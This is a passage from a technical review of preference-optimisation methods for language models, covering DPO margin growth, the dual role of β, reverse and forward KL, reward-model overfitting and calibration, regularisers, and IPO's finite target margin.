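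Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation is not guaranteed to hold throughout DPO training of a large model. It is least reliable in the limit, where the parameters are far from θ₀ and the formula can even give a response a log-probability above zero, which means a probability above 1. The reduction is more reliable during a stretch of training in which the gradients g_i have barely changed but the easy pairs have already lost most of their influence on the updates. Whether real runs include such a stretch would have to be measured.

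### One pair, solved exactly

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) solves the case of a single pair, where the prompt has exactly two possible responses, without a linear approximation. The policy has one free parameter for each response, a_w and a_l, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Then log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) = a_w − a_l, and Δ differs from this only by a constant that depends on the reference model.

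Gradient descent on −log σ(βΔ) with step size η raises a_w at the rate ηβσ(−βΔ) and lowers a_l at the same rate. The margin grows at twice that rate. Measuring time in units that absorb the factor 2η gives

Δ' = βσ(−βΔ).

To solve this equation, let u = exp(βΔ), so that σ(−βΔ) = 1/(1 + u). Then

u' = βuΔ' = β²u/(1 + u), or (1 + 1/u)u' = β².

Integrating both sides gives

u + log u = β²t + C,

with C = 1 if training starts at Δ = 0. The time needed to reach a reward margin m = βΔ is therefore

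t = (e^m + m − 1)/β².

For β = 0.1, a common setting, this gives:

| Reward margin | Δ in nats | Predicted preference probability | Time t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.731 | 272 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.881 | 839 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.9933 | 15,200 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.99995 | 2.2 million |

At a reward margin of 5, the policy has raised the ratio of y_w's probability to y_l's by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Reaching a margin of 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5. At large t, Δ is close to log(β²t)/β, which matches the linearised result for many pairs.

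An explicit KL penalty gives a different equation. For the RLHF objective with a fixed reward, Xu and colleagues derive a push on Δ proportional to

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − βΔ.

The last term pulls the policy back toward the reference model and gets stronger as the policy moves away, so Δ stops growing when it equals the reward gap divided by β. In DPO, the upward push on Δ is βσ(−βΔ), which shrinks as Δ grows but stays positive.

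The reference model has little influence on these dynamics. It sets the point from which Δ is measured, and Δ starts at zero regardless of how the reference model ranks the two responses. A pair that the reference model ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore starts with the same gradient weight, β/2, as a pair that it ranks wrongly.

In a real network, t is not the number of training steps, because the push on a pair's margin also contains the squared norm of the gradient of Δ, which varies between pairs and changes during training. Other pairs also contribute through shared parameters, and their contributions can be negative. Xu and colleagues therefore fit an effective coupling strength to each experiment instead of predicting it. They treat Adam as a change of time scale that multiplies the push by a positive factor. This changes how fast the margin moves but does not create a point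 where the push is zero. With more than two possible responses, Δ no longer determines the individual probabilities.

### The two roles of β

The solution contains β in two places. The product β²t sets how quickly the reward margin grows, and the relation Δ = m/β sets how many nats of log-ratio margin correspond to each unit of reward margin. A larger β speeds up the growth of the reward margin but makes each unit of it cost fewer nats. These effects pull the drift in opposite directions, as the one-pair solution shows:

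| β | Δ at t = 1,000 | Δ at t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 218 |
| 0.05 | 18.8 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 21.8 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 20 |

At t = 100,000, drift decreases as β increases across the whole table. At t = 1,000, drift is greatest near β = 0.1, and the policy trained with the smallest β has hardly moved from the reference model.

At a fixed time, the derivative of Δ with respect to β has the same sign as (2 − m)(e^m − 1), where m is the reward margin. Under plain gradient descent, raising β therefore increases drift when the margin is below 2, which corresponds to a predicted preference probability of 0.88, and reduces drift only when the margin is above 2.

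*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) reports the same pattern in a language model. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference data, with stochastic gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The table gives averages on validation data for some of the values of β, at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss (computed with β = 1 for every run):

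| β | Mean Δ | KL(π‖π_ref) per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16.2 | 0.042 |
| 0.001 | 28.1 | 0.353 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 0.540 |
| 0.04 | 29.4 | 0.130 |
| 0.3 | 12.3 | 0.010 |

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a stopping rule. Suppose that training on a pair effectively ends once the push βσ(−βΔ) falls below a tolerance τ, which stands for gradient noise, a falling learning rate and a limited number of steps. The final margin is then

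Δ = (1/β)·log(β/τ − 1), for β > 2τ.

If β is below 2τ, the push is too weak from the start and the policy stays at the reference model. The margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ and declines at larger β. The curve follows the shape of the measurements well, but Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs, so the fit is only a consistency check.

The usual settings of β lie to the right of the peak in this experiment. Developers also tend to use Adam, which largely removes the effect of β on speed. Every DPO gradient has a factor of β, which cancels in Adam's update unless the gradients are tiny compared with Adam's constant ε. For one run with Qwen3-4B, Kruzhilov estimates that β would have to fall to about 6.5 × 10^(−7) for half the cancellation to be lost at the start of training, far below the common range of 0.01 to 0.2.

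Kruzhilov divides the DPO loss by β and subtracts a constant, which removes the factor of β from the gradient without changing how the loss ranks parameter settings. The one-pair equation becomes Δ' = σ(−βΔ), so a larger β means less drift at every moment after the start. The margin still has no upper limit, because σ(−βΔ) is positive for every finite Δ.

The defenders of β therefore have a good argument about finite training runs. Under the original one-pair equation, a policy with β = 0.1 reaches Δ = 50 at t = 15,200. With β = 0.5, the same Δ requires a reward margin of 25 and takes about 19 million times as long, so the larger β effectively limits Δ in a run of fixed length with plain gradient descent. A larger β offers less protection with Adam, because margins can then grow much faster than log t.

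The two roles also make the DPO loss a poor measure of drift, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, with β = 0.01 in one setting and with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate in another. From the first epoch onward, the validation losses differed by at most 0.005, but the KL divergence was about three to four times as large with the smaller β. The two settings also differed by about 14 percentage points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares responses. In a similar comparison on HelpSteer3, training with β = 0.05 and β = 0.1 ended with nearly equal losses but a tenfold difference in KL divergence.

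β also reflects label noise, so it is not purely a penalty on drift. Suppose that the annotators' choices follow σ(gap/s), where a larger s means noisier judgments, and let λ be the weight on the drift penalty in the RLHF objective. Kruzhilov shows that the β in the DPO loss then equals λ/s. The preference data cannot separate λ from s, so raising β could equally mean penalizing drift more or assuming that the labels are less noisy.

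Xu and colleagues compared DPO with SimPO, which uses a logistic loss without a reference model. On 500 mathematics problems, the divergence from the starting model grew by a factor of 214 under SimPO and 2.6 under DPO. This suggests that the reference model restrains drift, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because SimPO also divides each log-probability by the length of the response. At the same β, a given reward margin therefore requires a much larger change in the log-probability of the whole response under SimPO.

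### What counts as drift

A large Δ on the training pairs is not the same as a large KL divergence, which also depends on the direction in which it is measured. The RLHF objective uses reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses. Usage varies, and Kruzhilov calls KL(π‖π_ref) the forward divergence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes reverse KL as mode-seeking, because it allows a policy to concentrate on a few good responses, and forward KL as mode-covering, because it favours a policy that keeps all plausible responses.

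The difference is easy to calculate for two responses that the reference model considers equally likely:

| Δ | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 24.3 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 49.3 |

As the policy's probability of y_l goes to zero, reverse KL approaches log 2, or about 0.69, while forward KL, which equals log cosh(Δ/2), grows like Δ/2 without bound. The RLHF penalty is β times the reverse KL, so with β = 0.1, the penalty for removing y_l altogether is only 0.069 units of reward. The optimal policy still keeps some probability on y_l when the reward gap is finite, because the marginal penalty for removing it, βΔ, goes to infinity as that probability goes to zero, even though the total penalty stays finite.

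The value log 2 is a special case of a general rule. Suppose that the policy gives up some responses completely and keeps the reference model's proportions among those in a surviving set S. Then π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(S) for every response in S. The log-ratio is the same for all of them, so

KL(π‖π_ref) = −log π_ref(S).

Forward KL is infinite as soon as the policy gives up any response that the reference model could produce.

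For long texts, −log π_ref(S) can be large. If at each of 500 tokens the policy rules out continuations that have a combined probability of 10% under the reference model, the surviving set has probability 0.9^500 under that model. The reverse KL is then 53 nats, although it is only 0.105 nats per token. At the peak of 1.00 nat per token in Kruzhilov's sweep, a 300-token response would total about 300 nats.

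If the reference model assigns a long response y_l a probability of e^(−300), reducing the policy's probability of y_l to zero barely changes reverse KL. Forward KL also barely changes as long as the policy's probability stays positive, because it weights the fall in log π(y_l|x) by e^(−300). A policy could therefore have huge margins on all its training pairs and still generate nearly the same text as the reference model.

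Real policies drift because they share parameters across responses. An update that lowers the probability of one rejected answer also changes the probabilities of many answers outside the dataset, and those probabilities do not affect the DPO loss. In Kruzhilov's runs on HelpSteer3, KL divergence and the mean margin rose and fell together over a wide range of β, but Kruzhilov does not propose this as a general law.

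## Whether a separately trained reward model avoids the problem

RLHF minimises the same logistic loss as DPO, but in a separate network, before policy training begins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this makes RLHF more robust. Training never reaches the infinite rewards that would minimise the loss, so in practice the reward model underfits, and developers often regularise it as well. The policy then trains against finite rewards, so the KL penalty still constrains it. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so by this argument it lacks that protection.

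Half of the argument follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Once reward training stops, every reward gap is finite, so the optimal log-ratio margin is also finite, however long the policy trains. Proposals to distil a trained reward model into the policy are based on the same reasoning.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also make the empirical claim that reward models underfit, but they do not measure this. The rewards stay finite only if someone stops training or adds a regulariser.

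A win for RLHF over DPO would not confirm the argument either, because the two methods can differ for reasons unrelated to separability. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) first compare the two methods with unlimited data, where single labels cause no trouble. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network cannot represent the optimal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is limited in this way, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. For limited data, they construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n samples, the error of a suitable sparse reward estimator shrinks like (k·log d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n.

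### Overfitting after one epoch

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that a reward model's test loss can rise after a single epoch (one pass through the data). Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) reproduced the effect in *Iterative Data Smoothing* and traced it to responses that appear in few comparisons.

The paper's smallest example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares A with B a thousand times and A with C once. A and B each win many of their comparisons, so the estimated gap between their rewards is finite and close to 1. C appears in only one comparison, so its fitted reward is infinite whichever response wins. A wins with probability 0.73, and C's fitted reward is then minus infinity. If C wins, which has probability 0.27, its fitted reward is plus infinity and a policy that maximises fitted reward always produces C.

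Zhu and colleagues also prove a version with random comparisons, where each of n comparisons pairs A with C with probability 1/n, and otherwise A with B. For any n above 500, the fitted model's expected loss exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount with probability at least 0.09. Exactly one comparison involves C about 37% of the time, and C wins it 27% of the time, which gives a probability of about 0.10, consistent with the bound.

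Zhu and colleagues then tested language models, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment to relabel a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model and trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the results. With the standard loss, the test loss began to rise after one to two epochs. Because the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, a failure of that model cannot explain the rise. The researchers' remedy, iterative data smoothing, softens the labels during training, and with it the loss kept falling.

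The policy results count against a simple version of the underfitting argument. Zhu and colleagues trained a policy against the reward model with the lowest validation loss, saved before overfitting began. Within a few thousand steps, the policy's reward according to the 6-billion-parameter model was falling again. Stopping the reward model's training early did not protect the policy, although errors on unfamiliar responses could cause the same decline without any growth in reward scale.

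Rare comparisons explain less in real data than in the three-response example, because most language-model datasets use each response only once. Every pair is then in C's position, connected to the rest only through shared parameters, so the explanation must concern features rather than single responses. The weight on a feature has a finite best value when many pairs share the feature and their labels conflict, but no finite best value when the feature occurs in only a few pairs, all labelled the same way.

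Very short training helps in the example by avoiding the infinite reward, but it makes the gaps between rewards wrong in a different way. Zhu and colleagues show that one gradient step from equal rewards makes each reward proportional to wins minus losses. With typical results, that difference is about +462 for A, −462 for B and +1 or −1 for C, so A ranks first whichever way C's single comparison went. But C also ranks far above B, although their true rewards are equal.

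A reward model can underfit its training labels and still overfit as a description of what people prefer. In the earlier example of a pair with one label and a true preference rate of 80%, the training optimum is an infinite gap. A fitted gap of 5 falls short of that optimum but is still 3.6 times the correct gap of 1.39. Once the gap exceeds about 3.3, the model's expected loss on new labels is higher than if it gave each response a probability of one half. The policy depends on how far the gap is from 1.39, and a finite gap can still be far from that value.

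### Reward scale and the KL coefficient

Separable data can leave a reward model's rankings sound while the scale of its rewards keeps growing. The simplest case is a model whose rewards are exactly right except for a common factor c. For a pair that people prefer 80% of the time:

| Factor c | Reward gap | Predicted probability | Accuracy on new labels | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.800 | 80% | 0.50 |
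| 2 | 2.77 | 0.941 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 4.16 | 0.985 | 80% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 0.999 | 80% | 1.39 |

A benchmark that counts correct rankings gives all four models the same score. The policy trained on them will differ, because the RLHF objective weighs rewards against KL divergence. Multiplying the rewards by 3 gives

E_π[3r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = 3·{E_π[r(x, y)] − (β/3)·KL(π‖π_ref)}.

Multiplying the KL-regularized objective by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so tripling the rewards has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by 3. The closed form of the optimal policy also shows this, because it depends on the reward only through r/β.

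Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses, and the correct reward gap between them is 1.39. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces the preferred response y_w with probability 0.8, at a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the reference model. If overtraining triples the rewards, the probability rises to 0.985 and the divergence to 0.61 nats. Lowering β to 1/3 with the original rewards has the same effect. β therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on drift, since the same β allows more drift when the reward model has trained for longer.

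If every reward is too large by the same factor, the developer can easily correct the scale. They can measure the KL divergence of the finished policy and raise β, or divide the rewards by their standard deviation before policy training. This is a real advantage of training the reward model separately, because DPO has no separate step between reward learning and policy training in which to rescale the rewards.

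However, the gaps grow by different factors. In the earlier example with scores for accuracy and clarity, the gaps of pairs 1 and 3 grew 2.9-fold between t = 10 and t = 1,000, while that of pair 2 grew 5.9-fold, so no single β compensates for both. Rescaling also doesn't help where the model has memorised a wrong label, because the gap there has the wrong sign.

### Measured calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted preference probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among pairs to which it gives a probability of 0.9, the favoured response wins 90% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE sorts predictions into bins and averages the absolute difference between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. In the table above, the calibration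 error is 0 for c = 1, 0.14 for c = 2 and 0.185 for c = 3.

The calibration error can never exceed 0.2 in that example, however large c becomes. A model that assigns probability 1 to every ranking it predicts has a calibration error equal to its error rate, whereas its expected loss has no upper limit. The calibration error can therefore show that a reward model is overconfident, but it is a poor measure of how far the model's scale has grown.

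Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model scores four candidate responses and should rank the correct one first. They converted the scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items, and computed the calibration error of the first-place probabilities. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. Calibration correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score. Among the benchmark's categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more a matter of degree in the first two categories, while a small mistake can ruin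 an answer in the latter two.

Some of that correlation may result from how calibration error is calculated. If most reward models are close to certain about their first choice, their calibration errors will roughly follow their error rates, and accurate models will look well calibrated whatever their scale. The benchmark also tests whether the model finds the designated best answer, not whether its probabilities match the rate at which people agree, which the Bradley-Terry model is supposed to estimate. Thies and colleagues leave open how miscalibration affects the policies that developers train on these rewards.

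The same difficulty arises with *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which tests reward models that predict a distribution over quality ratings. On the original RewardBench, a Qwen-2.5-32B baseline had a calibration error of 26.7% and an accuracy of 69.6%, while the best rating-based model had a calibration error of 5.2% and an accuracy of 90.9%. Calibration error was about 80% lower, but the error rate was also 70% lower, so better ranking could account for much of the improvement in calibration. The calibration figures also refer to three broad quality tiers (bad, normal and good), so they do not directly measure the calibration of the pairwise probabilities in the logistic loss.

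### Unstable predictions near certainty

Extreme probabilities also affect pairs that the data never compares. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider three responses, X, Y and Z. In the Bradley-Terry model the gap between X and Y is the gap between X and Z plus the gap between Z and Y. Two probabilities therefore determine the third. If Z beats Y with probability 0.02, the gap between them is −3.89, and the other values follow:

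| Probability that X beats Z | Gap between X and Z | Implied probability that X beats Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 3.90 | 0.501 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.669 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.995 |

The first and last rows differ by two percentage points on the pair in the training data, but the implied probability for the unseen pair rises from about 0.5 to 0.995. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the last value, but their formula gives 0.995.) Around the middle row, a small change in the probability for the training pair changes the implied probability about 22 times as much.

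This happens because the logistic function is nearly flat where its output is close to 0 or 1. A change of 5.3 in the reward gap barely changes the training pair's probability, but it carries over in full to the unseen pair's reward gap, which is the difference between two large gaps. Late training on separable data produces these conditions, so two runs of different length can give nearly the same probabilities for every training pair and very different ones for new pairs. If all gaps grew by the same factor, the ranking of X and Y would stay the same, but uneven growth can change it.

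Xu and Kankanhalli tested for the effect by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons. The second animal's win rate against the third varied across datasets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and no comparison paired the first with the third. Small changes in the data moved the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some of these jumps fell outside the range where the formula predicts high sensitivity, which they tentatively attribute to biases in the language model and optimisation difficulties. Because the experiment used DPO, it suggests that the instability comes with the Bradley-Terry model and does not require a separate reward model.

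They describe a trade-off between modelling near-unanimous preferences faithfully and keeping predictions stable. A regulariser on the reward model makes predictions more stable by weakening those preferences, provided that it limits the reward gaps between responses.

### Regularisers for reward models

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that within one epoch, the gaps between the hidden states that the transformer feeds into the final linear layer grew, while the norm of that layer's weights stayed near 1. Because gradient descent was enlarging the features rather than the final weights, the theorem for linear models with fixed features does not describe such a run, and weight decay on the last layer alone would not have restrained the growth.

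The proposed remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the average reward in each training batch. The loss still has no finite minimiser when every response appears in only one pair. If each preferred response gets a reward of M and each rejected one −M, the average is zero and so is the penalty. The logistic loss on each pair is log(1 + e^(−2M)), which keeps falling as M grows. The penalty limits the overall level of the rewards, which the logistic loss does not constrain, but it does not limit the gap between preferred and rejected responses.

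The regularised models nevertheless did better than the standard ones when Hong and colleagues tested them on new prompts, on responses from language models absent from the training data, and on both together. At 8 billion parameters, the method added more than 5% on the harder comparisons of RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark. Policies trained on the regularised rewards gave 40% shorter answers on AlpacaEval 2 and had a 7% higher win rate. A regulariser can evidently help within a finite run without changing the eventual outcome of minimising the loss. Hong and colleagues define over-optimisation as ranking accuracy rising on familiar data while performance on unfamiliar data suffers, so their results also qualify the idea that only the scale suffers.

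*When Distance Distracts* (2025) proposes a different correction, NormBT, which normalises the updates from the Bradley-Terry loss. Pairs with distant representations have longer difference vectors, so they cause larger updates. Rescaling each pair's contribution by a positive factor can balance these updates but cannot create a finite minimiser, because the earlier proof that a linear model's gradient never vanishes on separable data holds for any positive weights.

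Ridge regularisation gives a linear reward model a finite optimum. It adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss, so enlarging the weights eventually increases this penalty by more than it reduces the preference loss. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) obtains a similar effect by adding fractional wins and losses to each matchup. Suppose a pair has one real label and the developer adds a fraction a of a win for each side. The reward gap that minimises the loss is then log((1 + a)/a), which is 2.40 for a = 0.1. Every gap in the data has a finite best value, although the overall level of the rewards is still arbitrary.

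The same formula emerges from a Bayesian reward model that Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, call ICRM. It reads a few example preferences along with the prompt and treats the probability z that y_w beats y_l as uncertain. For each response, the network outputs a utility and a confidence score. Together they define a Beta distribution q over z, a flexible distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The mean of q is σ of the utility gap, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the confidence scores determine how narrow it is. The loss on one pair is

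−E_q[log z] + λ·KL(q‖p),

where p is a prior distribution, here the uniform one.

Hong, Tang and Wang prove that this loss has a unique finite minimiser in the mean and the concentration of q. The step that gave the optimal policy in RLHF also works here. Dividing the loss by λ and combining the two terms turns it into the KL divergence of q from a distribution proportional to p·z^(1/λ), plus a constant. With a uniform prior, that distribution is itself a Beta distribution, so q can match it exactly. Its mean is (1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ), and the corresponding utility gap is log(1 + 1/λ):

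| λ | Optimal preference probability | Optimal utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.69 |

The theorem assumes that the outputs for each pair can be set freely, without reference to the network's weights. The limit on the gaps still holds for a network, because the loss rises without bound as any training probability approaches 1. Whether the weights that minimise the loss are finite depends on the network. For example, a linear model can give every pair the optimal gap with finite weights if the difference vectors are linearly independent.

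The optimal gap is also the same for every pair with a single label, whether people would agree with the label 60% or 99% of the time. The penalty limits overconfidence, but the model can recover the true agreement rates only by generalising across similar pairs. The limit can be loose, because one version of the method divides λ by the number of examples in the prompt. With λ = 0.1 and 16 examples, the optimal gap is 5.08, which corresponds to a probability of 0.994.

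An ablation with Qwen3-4B isolates the effect of the KL term. Hong, Tang and Wang reversed a fraction of the example preferences and checked how often the model followed the reversed preference on new pairs. Ideally, the two fractions would match. The average discrepancies were:

| Training loss | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ICRM without the KL term | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
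| ICRM with fixed λ | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ICRM with λ divided by the number of examples | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The Bayesian form alone made little difference, but the KL term roughly halved the discrepancy with 16 or more examples. The discrepancy measures how closely the model's choices follow the examples. The paper calls it a calibration error, but it doesn't measure whether the model's stated probabilities match human agreement.

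There is less evidence on the resulting policies. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with ICRM rewards solved 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems at λ = 0.1, compared with 51.4% when trained with a standard Bradley-Terry reward model. At λ = 0.5, which implies a smaller gap, it solved 50.2%. The two kinds of reward model also had different base networks, and only ICRM used worked examples, so the comparison does not show that the finite minimiser caused the gain.

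## The case for a loss with a finite target margin

A penalty can give the reward gap a finite best value while keeping the logistic loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose replacing the loss, because they think the problem is an objective that rewards a larger gap however large the gap already is. Their replacement has a finite target margin, at which the gradient for a pair is zero. Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, argues the same from the formula for the optimal policy. That formula gives a finite Δ for any finite reward gap, so training should bring Δ to that value and keep it there.

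### From preference rates to a squared loss

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a general objective:

E[Ψ(p(y beats y'))] − τ·KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π and y' from μ.

Here μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ is the weight on the KL penalty, like β in RLHF. RLHF and DPO correspond to setting Ψ to the log-odds, which is unbounded. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead uses the simplest bounded function, the identity Ψ(q) = q.

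Let g(y) be the rate at which y beats a response drawn from μ. With the identity, g takes the place of the reward, and the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(g(y)/τ). Taking the ratio for two responses cancels the normalising constant:

Δ(y, y') = (g(y) − g(y'))/τ.

Since g lies between 0 and 1, this margin can never exceed 1/τ, even if every preference is unanimous. To reach it by training, one can minimise the average over pairs from μ of

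(Δ(y, y') − (g(y) − g(y'))/τ)².

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is the only minimum of this loss when μ and π_ref can produce the same responses.

In practice nobody knows g, so the next step replaces g(y) − g(y') with the label I, which is 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost. For a given pair, the average of I is p(y beats y'), which generally differs from g(y) − g(y'), but the replacement changes the average loss only by a constant. This is because, after expanding the squares, the only term that involves both the policy and the preferences is the product of Δ with g(y) − g(y') in the original loss, or with I in the new one. Δ equals s(y) − s(y'), where s(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and y and y' are independent draws from μ, so both products have the same average as (2g(y) − 1)·s(y).

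Each preference pair then enters the loss twice, as (y_w, y_l) with label 1 and as (y_l, y_w) with label 0:

½[(Δ − 1/τ)² + Δ²] = (Δ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss, (Δ − 1/(2τ))². With τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5 nats. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent form, −Δ + τΔ² up to a constant. The first term lowers the loss by the same amount for every extra nat of margin, while the second adds a penalty that grows with the square of the margin.

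### Two and three responses

Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, that everyone prefers y₁ to y₂, and that π_ref and μ are uniform. A draw from μ is y₁ half the time, and a response beats itself at a rate of ½. Therefore g(y₁) = ½·½ + ½·1 = ¾ and g(y₂) = ¼, which gives Δ = 1/(2τ) and π(y₁) = σ(1/(2τ)). DPO's optimum is π(y₁) = 1 at every setting:

| τ (or β for DPO) | π(y₁) under IPO | π(y₁) under DPO |
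|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.512 | 1 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three responses, with one comparison per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. This total ordering is completely separable. Each policy was a softmax over three parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 on batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement. They repeated each setting with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always producing a, whatever the value of τ. IPO kept the policy close to the uniform reference model when τ was large.

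The formula for the optimal policy gives the probabilities that IPO should reach. The three win rates against a uniform μ are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so:

| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.321 | 0.230 |
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.333 | 0.322 |

A companion example is less convincing. The paper reports that DPO drives the probability of a response c that never wins to zero, but the printed dataset contains only one win for a over b and one for b over a. Neither loss function then has a term in c, so minimizing them doesn't require lowering its probability. DPO would drive c's probability to zero if c lost a comparison and won none.

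### Approaching the target

Xu and colleagues solve the one-pair equation for IPO as they do for DPO. They write the loss as (τΔ − ½)², which has the same minimum. In the same units of time,

Δ' = τ − 2τ²Δ, so Δ(t) = (1/(2τ))·(1 − e^(−2τ²t)) if training starts at Δ = 0.

The remaining distance to the target shrinks exponentially. At τ = 0.1 it halves every 35 units of time:

| t | Δ under IPO, τ = 0.1 | Δ under DPO, β = 0.1 |
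|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| 100,000 | 5.0 | 69 |

The two losses change the pair's margin at a similar rate until about t = 100, and the target makes a difference only after that. Adam changes how fast the margin moves but not the margin at which the gradient is zero.

With many pairs the target is only approximate. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with IPO at five values of τ, for 1,000 steps each:

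| τ | Target 1/(2τ) | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.9 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 26.2 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

(Their analysis of IPO leaves the reference term out of Δ, which shifts the fixed point by a constant.) The average error is 33%. They attribute the shortfall at the smallest τ to the short runs and the overshoot at the largest τ to measurement noise. In other experiments with a target of 5, the final margin was 0.4 on one set of mathematics problems and 8.5 on another. IPO evidently keeps margins small, but 1/(2τ) does not predict them closely.

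### Shifting the logistic curve

Some losses contain a number called a margin and still have no target. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open language models, describes a reward model with the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m),

where m depends on how strongly the annotator preferred y_w, on a scale of four ratings from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". In the larger of two settings, m was 3, 2, 1 or 0.

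The push on the reward gap is σ(m − gap), which is positive at every finite gap. When the gap equals m, the push is ½, the same as under the ordinary logistic loss at a gap of zero. As Xu and colleagues point out, the shift only changes the starting point. Late in training, the gap on an isolated pair is about log t + m, which is m larger than it would be without the shift. For a linear reward model on separable data, the shift eventually amounts to multiplying the push on each pair by e^m, which is about 20 when m is 3. This constant factor changes neither the logarithmic growth of the weights nor the max-margin direction.

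The measurements fit this account. The margin term improved accuracy on helpfulness, especially for pairs with clearly different responses, but it also pushed reward scores towards two extremes, more so with larger margins. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the term because its benefit diminished as the data grew. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that training on the strength of preferences has not become standard practice.

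Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, subtract a constant γ inside the logistic function, which they call a target reward margin and compare to IPO's. The gradient of the loss with respect to SimPO's length-normalised reward gap has magnitude σ(γ − gap). This is again positive everywhere, so training keeps pushing the gap up even after it exceeds γ.

Meng and colleagues found that raising the target margin γ made the model rank more held-out pairs correctly. As γ increased, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell, and the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses declined. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they had fine-tuned themselves, setting γ to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 16.8%. For an off-the-shelf instruction-tuned Mistral, the same change lowered it only from 32.1% to 30.9%. Pushing harder to separate preferred from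 rejected responses can therefore improve a finite training run, but only up to a point.

### Pairs beyond the target

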